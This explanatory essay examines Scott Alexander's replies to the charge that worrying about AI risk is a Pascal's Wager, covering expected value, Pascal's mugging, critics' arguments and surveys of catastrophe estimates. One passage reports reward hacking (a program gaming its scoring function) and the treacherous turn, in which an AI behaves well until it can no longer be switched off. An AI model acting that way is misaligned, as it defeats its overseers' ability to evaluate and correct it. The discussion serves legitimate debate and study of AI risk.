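# Scott Alexander's Reply to the Objection That AI Risk Is a Pascal's Wager

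## What is the Pascal's Wager objection to worrying about AI?

Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than a decade. Some critics call worrying about AI a Pascal's Wager, meaning that the danger has a tiny probability and looks important only because the stakes are so large. Alexander replied in blog posts from 2015, including *Stop Adding Zeroes* on Slate Star Codex, that the probabilities are not tiny. His better-known Superintelligence FAQ, which he published on the forum LessWrong in September 2016, does not include this reply or mention Pascal's Wager.

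The worry is that a superintelligence, an AI much more intelligent than any human, might cause an existential catastrophe. This means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. There are no past cases from which to estimate the odds, so people who want to know how much effort the danger deserves have borrowed the idea of expected value from gambling.

### Expected value and the original wager

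Pascal's Wager uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a fair-coin game that costs a dollar to play and pays three dollars on heads and nothing on tails. The player ends up either two dollars ahead or one dollar behind, so the expected value is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2), or fifty cents. Not playing is worth zero, so a player who goes by expected value should play.

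The same calculation works for rare events with high stakes. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) supposes that mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%. With more than eight billion people alive, that would save over eight million lives in expectation.

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, was one of the first people to reason like this about God. In notes published in 1670 as the *Pensées*, he asked which way a sensible person should bet on God's existence, rather than trying to prove it. Philosophers now usually present his main argument as a table, in which f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for any finite values.

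| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Live as a believer | ∞ | f₁ |
| Live as an unbeliever | f₂ | f₃ |

Pascal's Wager is the argument that any chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to live as a believer. If God exists with probability p, living as a believer has an expected value of (∞ × p) + f₁ × (1 − p), where f₁ is the finite value of living as a believer if God does not exist. This is infinite for any p above zero, while the expected value of living as an unbeliever is always finite.

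One standard fault is that the infinite reward outweighs everything else in the table, so the size of p makes no difference. A person who thinks God's existence is a coin toss and a person who puts it at one in a trillion get identical advice. Worse, the choice of action makes no difference either. Suppose someone tosses a coin and resolves to believe only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this plan is as good as believing outright. The philosophers Duff and Hájek pressed this point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends it to a person who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger. That person still has some small chance of ending up a believer, and a small chance of infinity is infinite too, so every possible act is equally good. Several philosophers have proposed repairs, mostly rules for ranking one infinite prospect above another.

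The wager's other standard fault is that rival gods promise the same reward. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason just as well this way. Others have extended the list of gods without limit, and it could easily include one who rewards only atheists. Defenders answer that some gods are more probable than others and that the bettor should choose the most probable. That may be right, but the bettor then has to argue about which god is most probable, which the wager had seemed to make unnecessary.

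Both faults recur when someone applies the wager to AI and keeps its infinite values. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, the philosopher Derek Leben (2020) treats the destruction of humanity by AI as an infinite loss, which seems to rule out building AI. He then adds a second infinite loss, in which humanity dies out because it lacked a superintelligence to save it. Leben argues that the two losses cancel, leaving only AI's ordinary benefits, so we should build it. That last step fails by the wager's own arithmetic, because an infinite loss plus any finite benefit is still an infinite loss, so the ordinary benefits can't make building AI the better choice.

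### Pascal's mugging

People who argue about AI risk mostly use finite numbers, so the relevant puzzle for them is a later one, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In it, a stranger claims to have magic powers from outside the simulation you live in, and threatens to use them to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you hand over five dollars.

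The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) 7.6 trillion layers high, and the stranger's number has one more arrow than that.

Nobody believes the stranger, but there is still some probability that he is telling the truth. To estimate it, Yudkowsky had in mind Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which a hypothesis loses half its probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A short program can produce 3↑↑↑↑3, so describing a threat of that size takes few bits, and the probability falls far more slowly than the number of victims rises. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give,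 for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay the mugger. He worried that an AI following the rule exactly would let the mugger's threat outweigh everything else in its calculations, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the idea of existential risk, turned the puzzle into a short dialogue with smaller sums. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger first offers money, and Pascal has a good defence because the more he is promised, the less he believes the mugger. He puts the chance of getting back ten times what is in the wallet at one in a thousand, and considers two thousand times as much far less likely.

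So the mugger claims to have magic powers and offers a different reward, any finite number of extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. He values his wallet at one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would be a fair trade. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected 100 days in return for one. Pascal has begun to doubt infinite values, but the mugger's powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

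The argument doesn't need an infinite payoff, only one that can grow faster than the listener's doubts. Once Pascal has named a probability, the mugger can name a payoff large enough to make up for it. Using a finite payoff also weakens the rival-gods reply. For that reply to work, paying the mugger would have to be exactly as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, because even a slight difference is multiplied by the enormous number.

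### How the charge reached AI

By August 2012, LessWrong readers were arguing over a warning from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, under the heading *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams* (2012). Szabo warned against movements that ask people to worry about, or hope for, very improbable outcomes with very large consequences. He confirmed that he meant singularitarians, people who expect machine intelligence to transform the world.

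Alexander answered a version that the journalist Dylan Matthews published three years later in Vox, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Matthews had attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out with evidence and calculation where a donation does the most good. He admired much of their work on poverty and factory farming, but he was dismayed to find them moving towards funding computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse, and to hear several of them call global poverty a "rounding error" by comparison.

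When Matthews expressed doubts, people often answered that even a tiny chance of reducing the danger outweighs poverty relief, because so many future people depend on it. People at the conference do seem to have talked this way. Ryan Carey did not dispute it in his critical *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), and a commenter who had been there reported the same experience. Carey instead objected that MIRI had disowned the argument years before.

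The figure for future people came from Bostrom, who had estimated that if humanity learns to travel between solar systems and to run human minds on computers, the future could hold 10^54 years of human life (a one followed by 54 zeros), or 10^52 lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom wrote that even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives (10^20). Multiplying these figures actually gives 10^30 lives, ten billion times more than he claimed.

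Matthews took the 10^52 lives and asked what a $1,000 gift to MIRI might do. The answer depends on the chance of making a difference, which is the amount by which a given person, donation or programme changes the chance of catastrophe. (The chance of catastrophe is the probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe at all, and it can be large even when the chance of making a difference is minute.) Matthews wrote that the gift might reduce the chance of catastrophe by 10^-17. It would then save 10^52 × 10^-17 = 10^35 lives in expectation, far more than a gift to any other charity. But the true figure could have dozens more zeros after the decimal point, at about 10^-65. The gift would then save 10^-13 of a life in expectation, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

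The gift is worth as much as saving one person for certain if its chance of making a difference is 10^-52. One of Matthews's two guesses is above that threshold and the other is below it, and they differ by a factor of 10^48. He did not believe anyone understood the risks well enough to tell which guess was closer to the truth. Alexander replied that the smaller number is absurd.

Using a smaller estimate of future lives does not help much. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave estimates of at least 10^35 lives without digital people and 10^58 with them, as Toby Newberry notes in *How many lives does the future hold*. Even with the lower estimate, the $1,000 in Matthews's first case still saves 10^18 lives.

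### Three complaints with one name

Matthews made several objections at once, as do most people who bring up Pascal. They are worth considering separately, because an answer to one may not answer the others.

The simplest version of the objection is that the probability is tiny, which evidence could show to be false. The critic says a sensible person should ignore people who worry about AI, just as they would ignore the mugger in Pascal's mugging. But the critic has to say which probability is tiny. It could be the chance of catastrophe or the chance of making a difference. A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, meant the chance that the enormous future population ever exists, and added that this chance falls as near-term extinction becomes more likely. If none of these probabilities is small, worrying about AI is not a Pascal's Wager. The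 forum's reference entry, *Pascal's mugging*, treats it as a mistake to apply the term to any case with high stakes, regardless of the odds.

Szabo objected instead that the number is invented. Anyone can work out the long odds of a lottery ticket, but a low estimate for a speculative disaster usually reflects poor evidence, and multiplying it by a billion does not improve the evidence. Matthews said much the same when he called the probabilities "literally just made up". One statistical reason to take this objection seriously is what *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* calls the optimizer's curse. Anyone who compares many options using rough estimates and picks the best-looking one will tend to pick an option whose estimate was too high, and rougher estimates lead to bigger disappointments. But a critic who says that nobody knows the number cannot also say that it is 10^-65. Carey accused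 Matthews of roughly this inconsistency, of mistaking deep uncertainty for deep scepticism.

Another objection is that the argument would justify anything. Matthews illustrated this with a wizard who announces that humanity is about to go extinct unless someone gives him $10 for a spell, a passage that a blogger reprinted six years later in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021). If the chance that the wizard is right is 10^-17 percent and 10^52 lives are at stake, the expected number saved is still above 10^30. The argument therefore implies that one should pay him, and the next wizard too. Better data about AI would not answer this objection, because it is aimed at the rule for making decisions. One could reject the rule, accept what philosophers call fanaticism (the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough good can always beat a modest good that is certain), or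 show that the case for working on AI never relied on tiny chances.

People still make this charge. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow made it in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, published on Pluralistic in April 2026, after sharing a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning. Bengio had insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow considered this a Pascal's Wager and asked, "how do you know when you've lost?" He wrote that the world had already spent $1.4 trillion trying to summon a god out of software, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted another two or three trillion. If that failed, he went on, Elon Musk would like to enclose the sun in solar collectors, and if one sun was not enough, there would be no reason to stop before two thousand.

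This is a version of the complaint that the argument would justify anything, since it objects that the argument has no stopping point. The objection is fair to raise with an investor, but it has less force against Bengio, because the trillions in Doctorow's example were spent on building AI and Bengio was asking for protection from it. Doctorow also doubts that present techniques will ever lead to intelligence, which is a version of the complaint about tiny probabilities. But he states that doubt at the start of the essay to disclose his position, and does not argue for it there. Bengio, by his own account, is "very certain" that superhuman AI is coming, so even if he is wrong, he is not acting on what he considers a tiny probability.

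## What did Alexander reply, and is the reply in the FAQ?

Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* covers six main questions: what a superintelligence is, whether it is too early to worry about one, why a fast takeoff might be dangerous, why a superintelligence would be hostile, whether there are easy ways to remove the danger, and what to do about it. None of them concerns Pascal's Wager. The FAQ includes no estimate of the probability of catastrophe or the number of future lives, so readers can't calculate an expected value from it.

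Alexander replied a year before the FAQ, in three Slate Star Codex posts published between May and August 2015. The FAQ adds some of his reasons for thinking that the danger is fairly likely and that work on it should start early.

### The FAQ's case for starting early

Alexander cites a survey in which leading AI scientists expected, on average, human-level AI as early as 2040 and AI above the human level soon after. He also gives a reason to think that people will get little warning. The length of takeoff, AI's climb from below human intelligence to far above it, depends on how far apart different minds really are. He imagines a scale on which a rat scores 10, a chimp 30, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If computers gained two points a year, they would need fifty years to get from the average person to Einstein.

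But evolution took about fifty million years to get from rat-like animals to chimps and only about five million to get from chimps to humans, and the difference between an average person and Einstein is ordinary human variation. So Alexander redraws the scale, with rats at 30, chimps at 60, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. If computers match rats in 2020 and still gain two points a year, they reach the average person in 2054 and Einstein in 2055.

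Takeoff could be even faster if someone moved a human-level program to a bigger computer, or if the program improved its own design. In 2016 the fastest supercomputer had about two hundred times the processing power that the Go program AlphaGo used in its championship match. Alexander admits this is extrapolation and describes runaway self-improvement as "just one more possibility". If takeoff is fast, though, safety research has to begin before the need for it is obvious.

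The FAQ ends with an argument that does look like a wager. If superintelligence turns out to be centuries away, Alexander writes, then "little will have been lost" by starting research too soon, but if it is imminent, the research is vital. Pascal offered a small loss against a large gain too, but so does anyone who sells fire insurance. The bet is a good one if

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that superintelligence comes soon enough for early research to matter, d is the amount by which the research would then lower the chance of catastrophe, L is how bad the catastrophe would be, and c is the cost of the research. If the catastrophe would be ten thousand times as bad as losing the research money, then p × d has to be above one in ten thousand. Because these stakes are finite, the size of the probability matters, and the FAQ's argument is Pascalian only if p × d is tiny and an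 astronomical L has to make up for it.

The survey is evidence about p. For d, the FAQ has only a list of research problems, such as how an AI that rewrites its own code could prove that its goals will stay the same. The claim that "little will have been lost" is also hasty. The field was certainly cheap, with a few dozen researchers and a few million dollars, but Matthews's complaint was that money spent on AI could have gone to people in poverty.

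Alexander tested a draft of the FAQ on readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, before he published it, and reported the results in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). About three thousand people took part (one reader counted 3,627 in the first round and 2,347 in the follow-up). Depending on the last digit of their birth date, they read the draft, one of three other essays on AI risk, or a placebo essay about whether we live in a simulation. Average concern about AI risk rose by about 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. All four AI essays raised concern more than the placebo did, with no significant difference among them, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

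The participants also rated each step of the argument after reading. They gave 7.1 out of 10 to the likelihood that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity, and 6.8 to the likelihood that a superintelligence would turn hostile. They were more doubtful that human-level AI would arrive before 2100 (5.9) and that it would become superintelligent within a year (5.2). Alexander found this encouraging, because AI could be dangerous without either happening. But the case for starting research now relies on both. A rating of 5 or 6 is still far above a Pascalian probability, although Alexander described these readers as "heavily selected for liking my writing".

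### Is it too early to help?

The earliest of the three posts, *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work* on Slate Star Codex, came out in May 2015 and grew out of a short argument that Alexander had given a commenter:

1. Humanity will eventually create human-level AI, unless it destroys itself first.
2. AI will then go on to become far more intelligent than people.
3. Human survival will eventually depend on whether the AI's goals match ours.
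4. Research done now can improve the odds that they do.
5. We should therefore probably start now.

Alexander was more than 95% confident in each of the first three steps and about 50% confident in each of the last two. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has roughly a one in five chance of being right (0.95³ × 0.5² ≈ 0.21). That is the probability that the research is worth doing, and the chance that it prevents a catastrophe could be much lower.

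Most commenters accepted the first three steps and said it was too early for the fourth. They discussed how Alan Turing might have tried to solve computer hacking in 1945, perhaps by recommending that punch cards be kept in a locked box, away from German spies. Alexander first answered that critics could "grumble about Pascal's Wager", but the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from a single fight as anyone had ever spent on AI risk.

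This argument is about c, the cost, and doesn't show that the probability is more than tiny. Pascal's bet was also supposed to require little. When Alexander summarizes the wager in the same post, all an unbeliever gains by being right is not having to go to church on Sundays. The boxing match is a good answer to someone who thinks AI risk gets too much money, but not to a critic who thinks tiny probabilities shouldn't move us at all.

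Alexander then made the stronger claim that AI risk matters as much as curing diseases or detecting asteroids, and he supported it with examples of problems that researchers had already found. One is that a system that learns from rewards may learn to seize control of the reward. People given a button that stimulates certain parts of their brain through electrodes have pressed it thousands of times an hour, and Alexander recalled a program that was supposed to evolve good code but instead hacked the function that scored it. Researchers could foresee this problem without knowing how future AI would be built. He also thought that waiting and running tests would fail to reveal some dangers. An AI might behave well while people could switch it off and change once they couldn't, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. These examples are a reasonable answer to the locked box of punch cards, since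 they suggest that early work can find real problems. It is harder to say how much that work lowers the chance of catastrophe, and Alexander didn't give a number.

Another of his examples was Pascal's Wager. He shared Yudkowsky's worry that someone could control an AI that acts on expected value by making an implausible threat. People mostly resist such reasoning even when they can't find the flaw in it, but Alexander knew of no way to give a computer the same resistance while keeping the mathematics that works well in everyday cases. He did not think the wager was a good argument, but he did not claim to have refuted it, and he wanted people to study it as part of AI safety.

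### How small can a probability be?

Matthews's article, published that August, included two guesses at how much a $1,000 gift to MIRI might lower the chance of catastrophe. In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, Alexander agreed that arguing from tiny odds was philosophically shaky. He wrote that the AI risk movement "neither depends on it nor uses it very often", but he still discussed the numbers.

Alexander asked readers to compare two stories. In one, the gift helps researchers to avert a hostile superintelligence. In the other, a scientist is about to switch on a hostile superintelligence when a tornado sucks him into the air (a chance of 10^-12 in any given second). A meteorite then hits him (10^-16) and a terrorist bomb blows him up (10^-15). Finally, a newspaper lands on his face, reporting that a presidential election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders (10^-4) has ended in a tie (10^-2),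 and that he has won the Powerball lottery for the second time running (10^-16). Multiplied together, these chances come to 10^-65. Alexander took Matthews's smaller guess to be 10^-66, which would make the gift ten times less likely to work than the second story is to happen.

The exponent is slightly off. Matthews's arithmetic implies 10^-65, exactly as likely as Alexander's story, and a week or so later Alexander wrote the figure as 10^-67. Matthews's number is still too low, since a donation to a research institute is surely more likely to help than that. If anything, the story should be more probable than Alexander allowed. He gave a contest between Trump and Sanders a probability of one in ten thousand, and within a year Trump was the Republican nominee and Sanders had come second for the Democrats.

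But Matthews offered two probabilities, and ruling out the smaller one leaves 10^-17, which is still so small that the gift looks good only because 10^52 possible lives are at stake. Alexander did not try to show that the true probability was higher. He went on to defend Bostrom's calculation, writing that people have to stretch their credulity to find numbers that make it fail. That may be true, but he had just said the movement doesn't need this argument, and someone who objects to paying Matthews's wizard would object to it too.

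His defence of made-up numbers is more persuasive. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had estimated that an average doctor adds about 4 years of healthy life each year, while $15,000 donated to the best charities adds about 300. Both figures are guesses, but even if the first were fifty times too low, donating would still do more good. A rough estimate can therefore settle a question if every believable number leads to the same answer. To apply this to a gift to MIRI, one would first have to know which numbers are believable, and Alexander had ruled out only the far end of the range.

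Alexander ended by writing that if Matthews really believed in numbers like 10^-66, he should consider asteroids, because the yearly chance that a giant one hits Earth is far higher. This changed the subject slightly, because 10^-66 was supposed to be the chance of making a difference, not the chance of a catastrophe. A donor could think an impact fairly likely and still doubt that $1,000 would do anything to stop it. Alexander didn't fully act on the calculation himself. He gave less than a third of his donations to charities working on existential risk, and admitted that he couldn't justify giving so little.

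In *On Overconfidence*, published on Slate Star Codex later that month, Alexander argued directly that the chance of catastrophe isn't tiny. The Global Priorities Project had released a calculator in which people chose how likely they thought dangerous superintelligence was within a century, and the lowest option was 0.01%. Some people complained that this was far too high. One commenter put the chance of even human-level AI this century at one in a million or less.

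Alexander replied that almost nobody is justified in being that certain. In experiments with true-or-false trivia questions, people who said they were 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time. People who put their chance of error at one in 100,000 were wrong 15% of the time, and those who put it at one in a million were wrong 5% of the time, or 50,000 times as often as they estimated.

To show what one in a million means, he imagined writing down a million predictions about the next century of technology, such as no superintelligent AI or no simple engineering fix for global warming. At 25 to a page, they would fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace*. Someone as confident as the commenter would have to expect no more than one mistake in all 27 books. Predictions that a technology won't arrive have an especially bad record. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine"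 less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce it.

Alexander also used a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom. By his account, the most-cited AI researchers gave human-level AI a 70% chance of arriving within a century, and superintelligence a 50% chance if it did. They put the chance of existential catastrophe at 10%. He multiplied these to get "a couple percent", and soon afterwards called it 4%. The exact product is 3.5%. But Alexander describes the 10% as the chance of catastrophe given human-level AI. If that's right, the 50% shouldn't be in the calculation, and the answer is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. Multiplying all three is right only if the researchers meant a 10% chance given superintelligence. Both results are tens of thousands of times higher than one in a million, although they rest on researchers' guesses about something that has never happened.

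Alexander himself raised the obvious problem with the calibration argument, which is that people are often right to give tiny probabilities. He could safely say that you won't win tomorrow's lottery, and he could fill his 27 books by naming a million ticket holders and predicting that each will lose. He compared this to darts. If half the target is red, only a superb player can promise to hit red, but if all except a millionth of it is red, anyone can. A Christian who says the odds that Jesus is God are fifty-fifty, because he either is or isn't, is treating a tiny part of the target as if it were half.

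Without this caveat, the argument would imply that nobody could put the chance of Pascal's mugger telling the truth below one in a million, so people would have to pay him. Because of the caveat, Alexander has to show that an AI catastrophe isn't also a tiny fraction of the possible outcomes. He uses the survey as part of his case. He also pointed out that there is more than one way to get to human-level AI, and that anyone who gives a very low estimate has to rule out all of them. If there is a 10% chance that a human brain is mostly a scaled-up rat brain, and a 10% chance that researchers can build something as clever as a rat this century, that route alone gives a 1% chance of human-level AI.

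This also answers people who say the odds are unknowable. Alexander told of bankers who, just before the financial crisis, gave their trading strategy a one in 10^135 chance of failing to perform as promised in a given year. The strategy then failed in the crisis. The chance that their model was wrong was much higher than the chance of failure it calculated. If we understand AI badly, that is a reason to avoid extreme probabilities in either direction. Alexander applied some of this doubt to himself, and opened the post by saying he wasn't very sure of his thesis.

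I think the argument succeeds against the commenter who said one in a million. It does much less for the $1,000 gift.

A single donation is a small part of a large effort, so a person can think its effect is tiny without being overconfident, just as they can think one lottery ticket has a tiny chance of winning.

### Who argued from tiny odds?

Alexander said at the start of *On Overconfidence* that its ideas would be basic to anyone who had read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. Yudkowsky had answered the Pascal objection in March 2009, in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*. He complained that people hear about a large payoff and dismiss an idea as a Pascal's Wager, when the size of the payoff was never the flaw in Pascal's argument. A large payoff doesn't make the probability small or mean that an opposite possibility cancels it out. One of his examples was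 cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, which he thought had a decent chance of working on ordinary scientific grounds. Alexander's posts make the same point about AI and add ways to check whether a probability really is tiny.

So at least one of the movement's founders had rejected the argument from tiny odds long before Matthews heard it, but many of its supporters had not. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, began meeting these supporters that year. He described them in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a longer companion to his September 2016 post *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. Most of the MIRI supporters he met, he recalled, argued mainly that the goal was so important that even an "infinitesimal chance of success" would make MIRI the best charity. Like Carey, he noted that MIRI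 itself opposed such arguments.

That fits what Matthews and another attendee reported from the 2015 conference. These accounts are a few people's memories of conversations, and the attendee, commenting on *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, warned against generalising from his own. But the accounts come from different years and from people with different views of AI risk. Together they make it hard to believe Alexander's claim that the movement seldom used the argument.

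His other claim, that the movement doesn't depend on the argument from tiny odds, holds up better. Karnofsky, for example, rejected that argument and for years was sceptical of MIRI, partly because he assumed that AI experts had strong objections they hadn't bothered to write down. After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he looked for those objections and didn't find them. By early 2015 he considered the risk real, and in 2016 he called work on it an outstanding philanthropic opportunity.

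Matthews has also changed his mind about some of this. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, published in April 2026, he reviewed how the movement's forecasts had turned out. One forecaster had projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and the real figure was on track to reach $650 billion to $700 billion. Matthews learned from "whiffing it in 2015" to take this group's wild-seeming predictions much more seriously.

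## Are the probabilities that matter really not tiny?

Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of catastrophe the way Matthews could check the investment forecasts that impressed him, by comparing them with what companies later spent. The best anyone can do is collect estimates from informed people and examine how those people reached them.

### Estimates of the chance of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the newest expert figures, from a survey in May and June 2026. AI experts estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause a disaster that killed more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% if by then it can match or beat the best people at mental and physical tasks. These experts would presumably give extinction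 lower odds, since it would take a far worse disaster. But their figures also leave out a future in which AI takes permanent control without killing many people, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

People who work on these risks give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard arrived with an average estimate of 50.5% for AI alone. Three-quarters of the mostly junior AI professionals in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* thought advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as extinction. None of these groups is a fair sample, because people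 who think the danger is negligible are less likely to take part.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a survey of 241 AI models, whose median answer was 10%. Their answers varied far less than those of human experts, but the models were trained on much of the same human writing, so these are far from 241 independent opinions.

In the most quoted survey, from 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The response rate was 15%, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. But the invitation did not mention risk,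 and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that researchers who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%.

Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, have been much less worried. In 2022, 80 of them spent several months debating 89 experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Rose Hadshar has described. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For a lesser AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Hardly anyone changed their mind, although the organisers paid people for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger tried to find out why. The sceptics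 put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the concerned group put it at 20%.

The sceptics' 0.12% is still 1,200 times as high as one in a million. Only a small minority of people in the 2022 tournament went that low for extinction from AI by 2100: seven gave a probability of exactly zero, and about one in twenty of the rest gave less than one in a million. For extinction by the end of 2030, however, the superforecasters' median was one in a million.

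More awkwardly, people's answers can depend on how they have to write them. In a 2023 experiment, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace doubts that this undermines her survey, because researchers who meant one in a million would more naturally have typed 0% or 1% than 5%, and those who had thought most about AI's effects gave similar or slightly higher figures. That is a fair defence of the view that AI researchers are worried, but repeating the experiment on them would be more reassuring.

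Alexander's own estimates are far from tiny. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023), he settled on a risk of about 33%, mainly that people would not survive, though he said he went back and forth more than he could justify. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), he considers the point after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to be rid of them, and gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass it will want to eliminate humanity. If humanity survives, he gives a 30% chance that something else will permanently curtail its potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values that controls the AI, or a nuclear war on the way there. Together these come to 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.3), or 44%. This total is higher than the 2023 figure because it includes outcomes in which people survive, and he has become more hopeful about survival itself.

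Other people who take the danger seriously disagree widely about how likely it is. The estimates Alexander collected in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to apparently more than 90% for Yudkowsky. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's estimate was 10–20%.

### Do the numbers rest on anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore all such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster might justify one. Forecasters can't extrapolate from past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, because there has never been an AI takeover. Astronomers can estimate the odds of a giant asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand the physics,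 but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and in the 2022 tournament the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster differed by a factor of at least a hundred.

A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overstate the chance of a one-in-a-million event ten-thousandfold. But such events are so small a part of ordinary forecasting that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better by one standard scoring method, and about a trillion by another. So a forecaster with a superb record could be enormously exaggerating the chance of catastrophe without anyone being able to tell.

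A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities makes it possible to track who is consistently right about AI progress. That is true, and a good record on AI progress is a good reason to listen to someone, but we can't tell from it whether they are right about extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that the true probability is one in a million. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist and estimated the risk at 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. By that standard, an optimist could still put the risk at 150 in a million. They mainly object to governments restricting what people may build because of a number that nobody can justify to the people those restrictions burden.

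Many people who call AI risk "Pascalian" seem to suspect that the case for worrying about it is, like Pascal's, pure reasoning with no track record behind it. This concerns them more than the size of the probability. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum described how the argument usually goes. The sceptic brings up Pascal, the other person replies that the probability is quite large, and the sceptic says that the percentages come from nowhere.

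In *On Overconfidence*, Alexander answered that deep uncertainty doesn't justify extreme confidence. This works against anyone who argues from "nobody knows" to a probability of one in a million. But it doesn't much help a government choose between 0.1% and 10%, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it without changing their conclusion. They already largely agree with Alexander that one can give probabilities for unique events.

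But a government that ignores the estimates still has to guess. As Grace argues, a decision to rush a technology or to regulate it depends on somebody's view of the harms, whether or not they write down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves guess when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One of their readers reasonably asked how they could be so sure of that if the risk is impossible to estimate.

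The writer Ozy Brennan's argument needs much less precision. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Brennan describes working on an article for the magazine Asterisk and asking people in AI safety for the chance of human extinction within ten years. They gave figures such as 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99%. Brennan believes none of these and, if forced to choose, would say perhaps 1%. But about 1% of people have red hair, and we reason about chances of that size all the time. Someone developing a malaria vaccine would find it absurd to be asked for the chance of extinction. Brennan thinks that being unsure whether a technology will kill everyone is enough to justify strict regulation, and that conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off.

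### A high risk does not rule out a mugging

A commenter on Brennan's post raised a different problem, that a typical person's chance of making a difference might still be vanishingly small.

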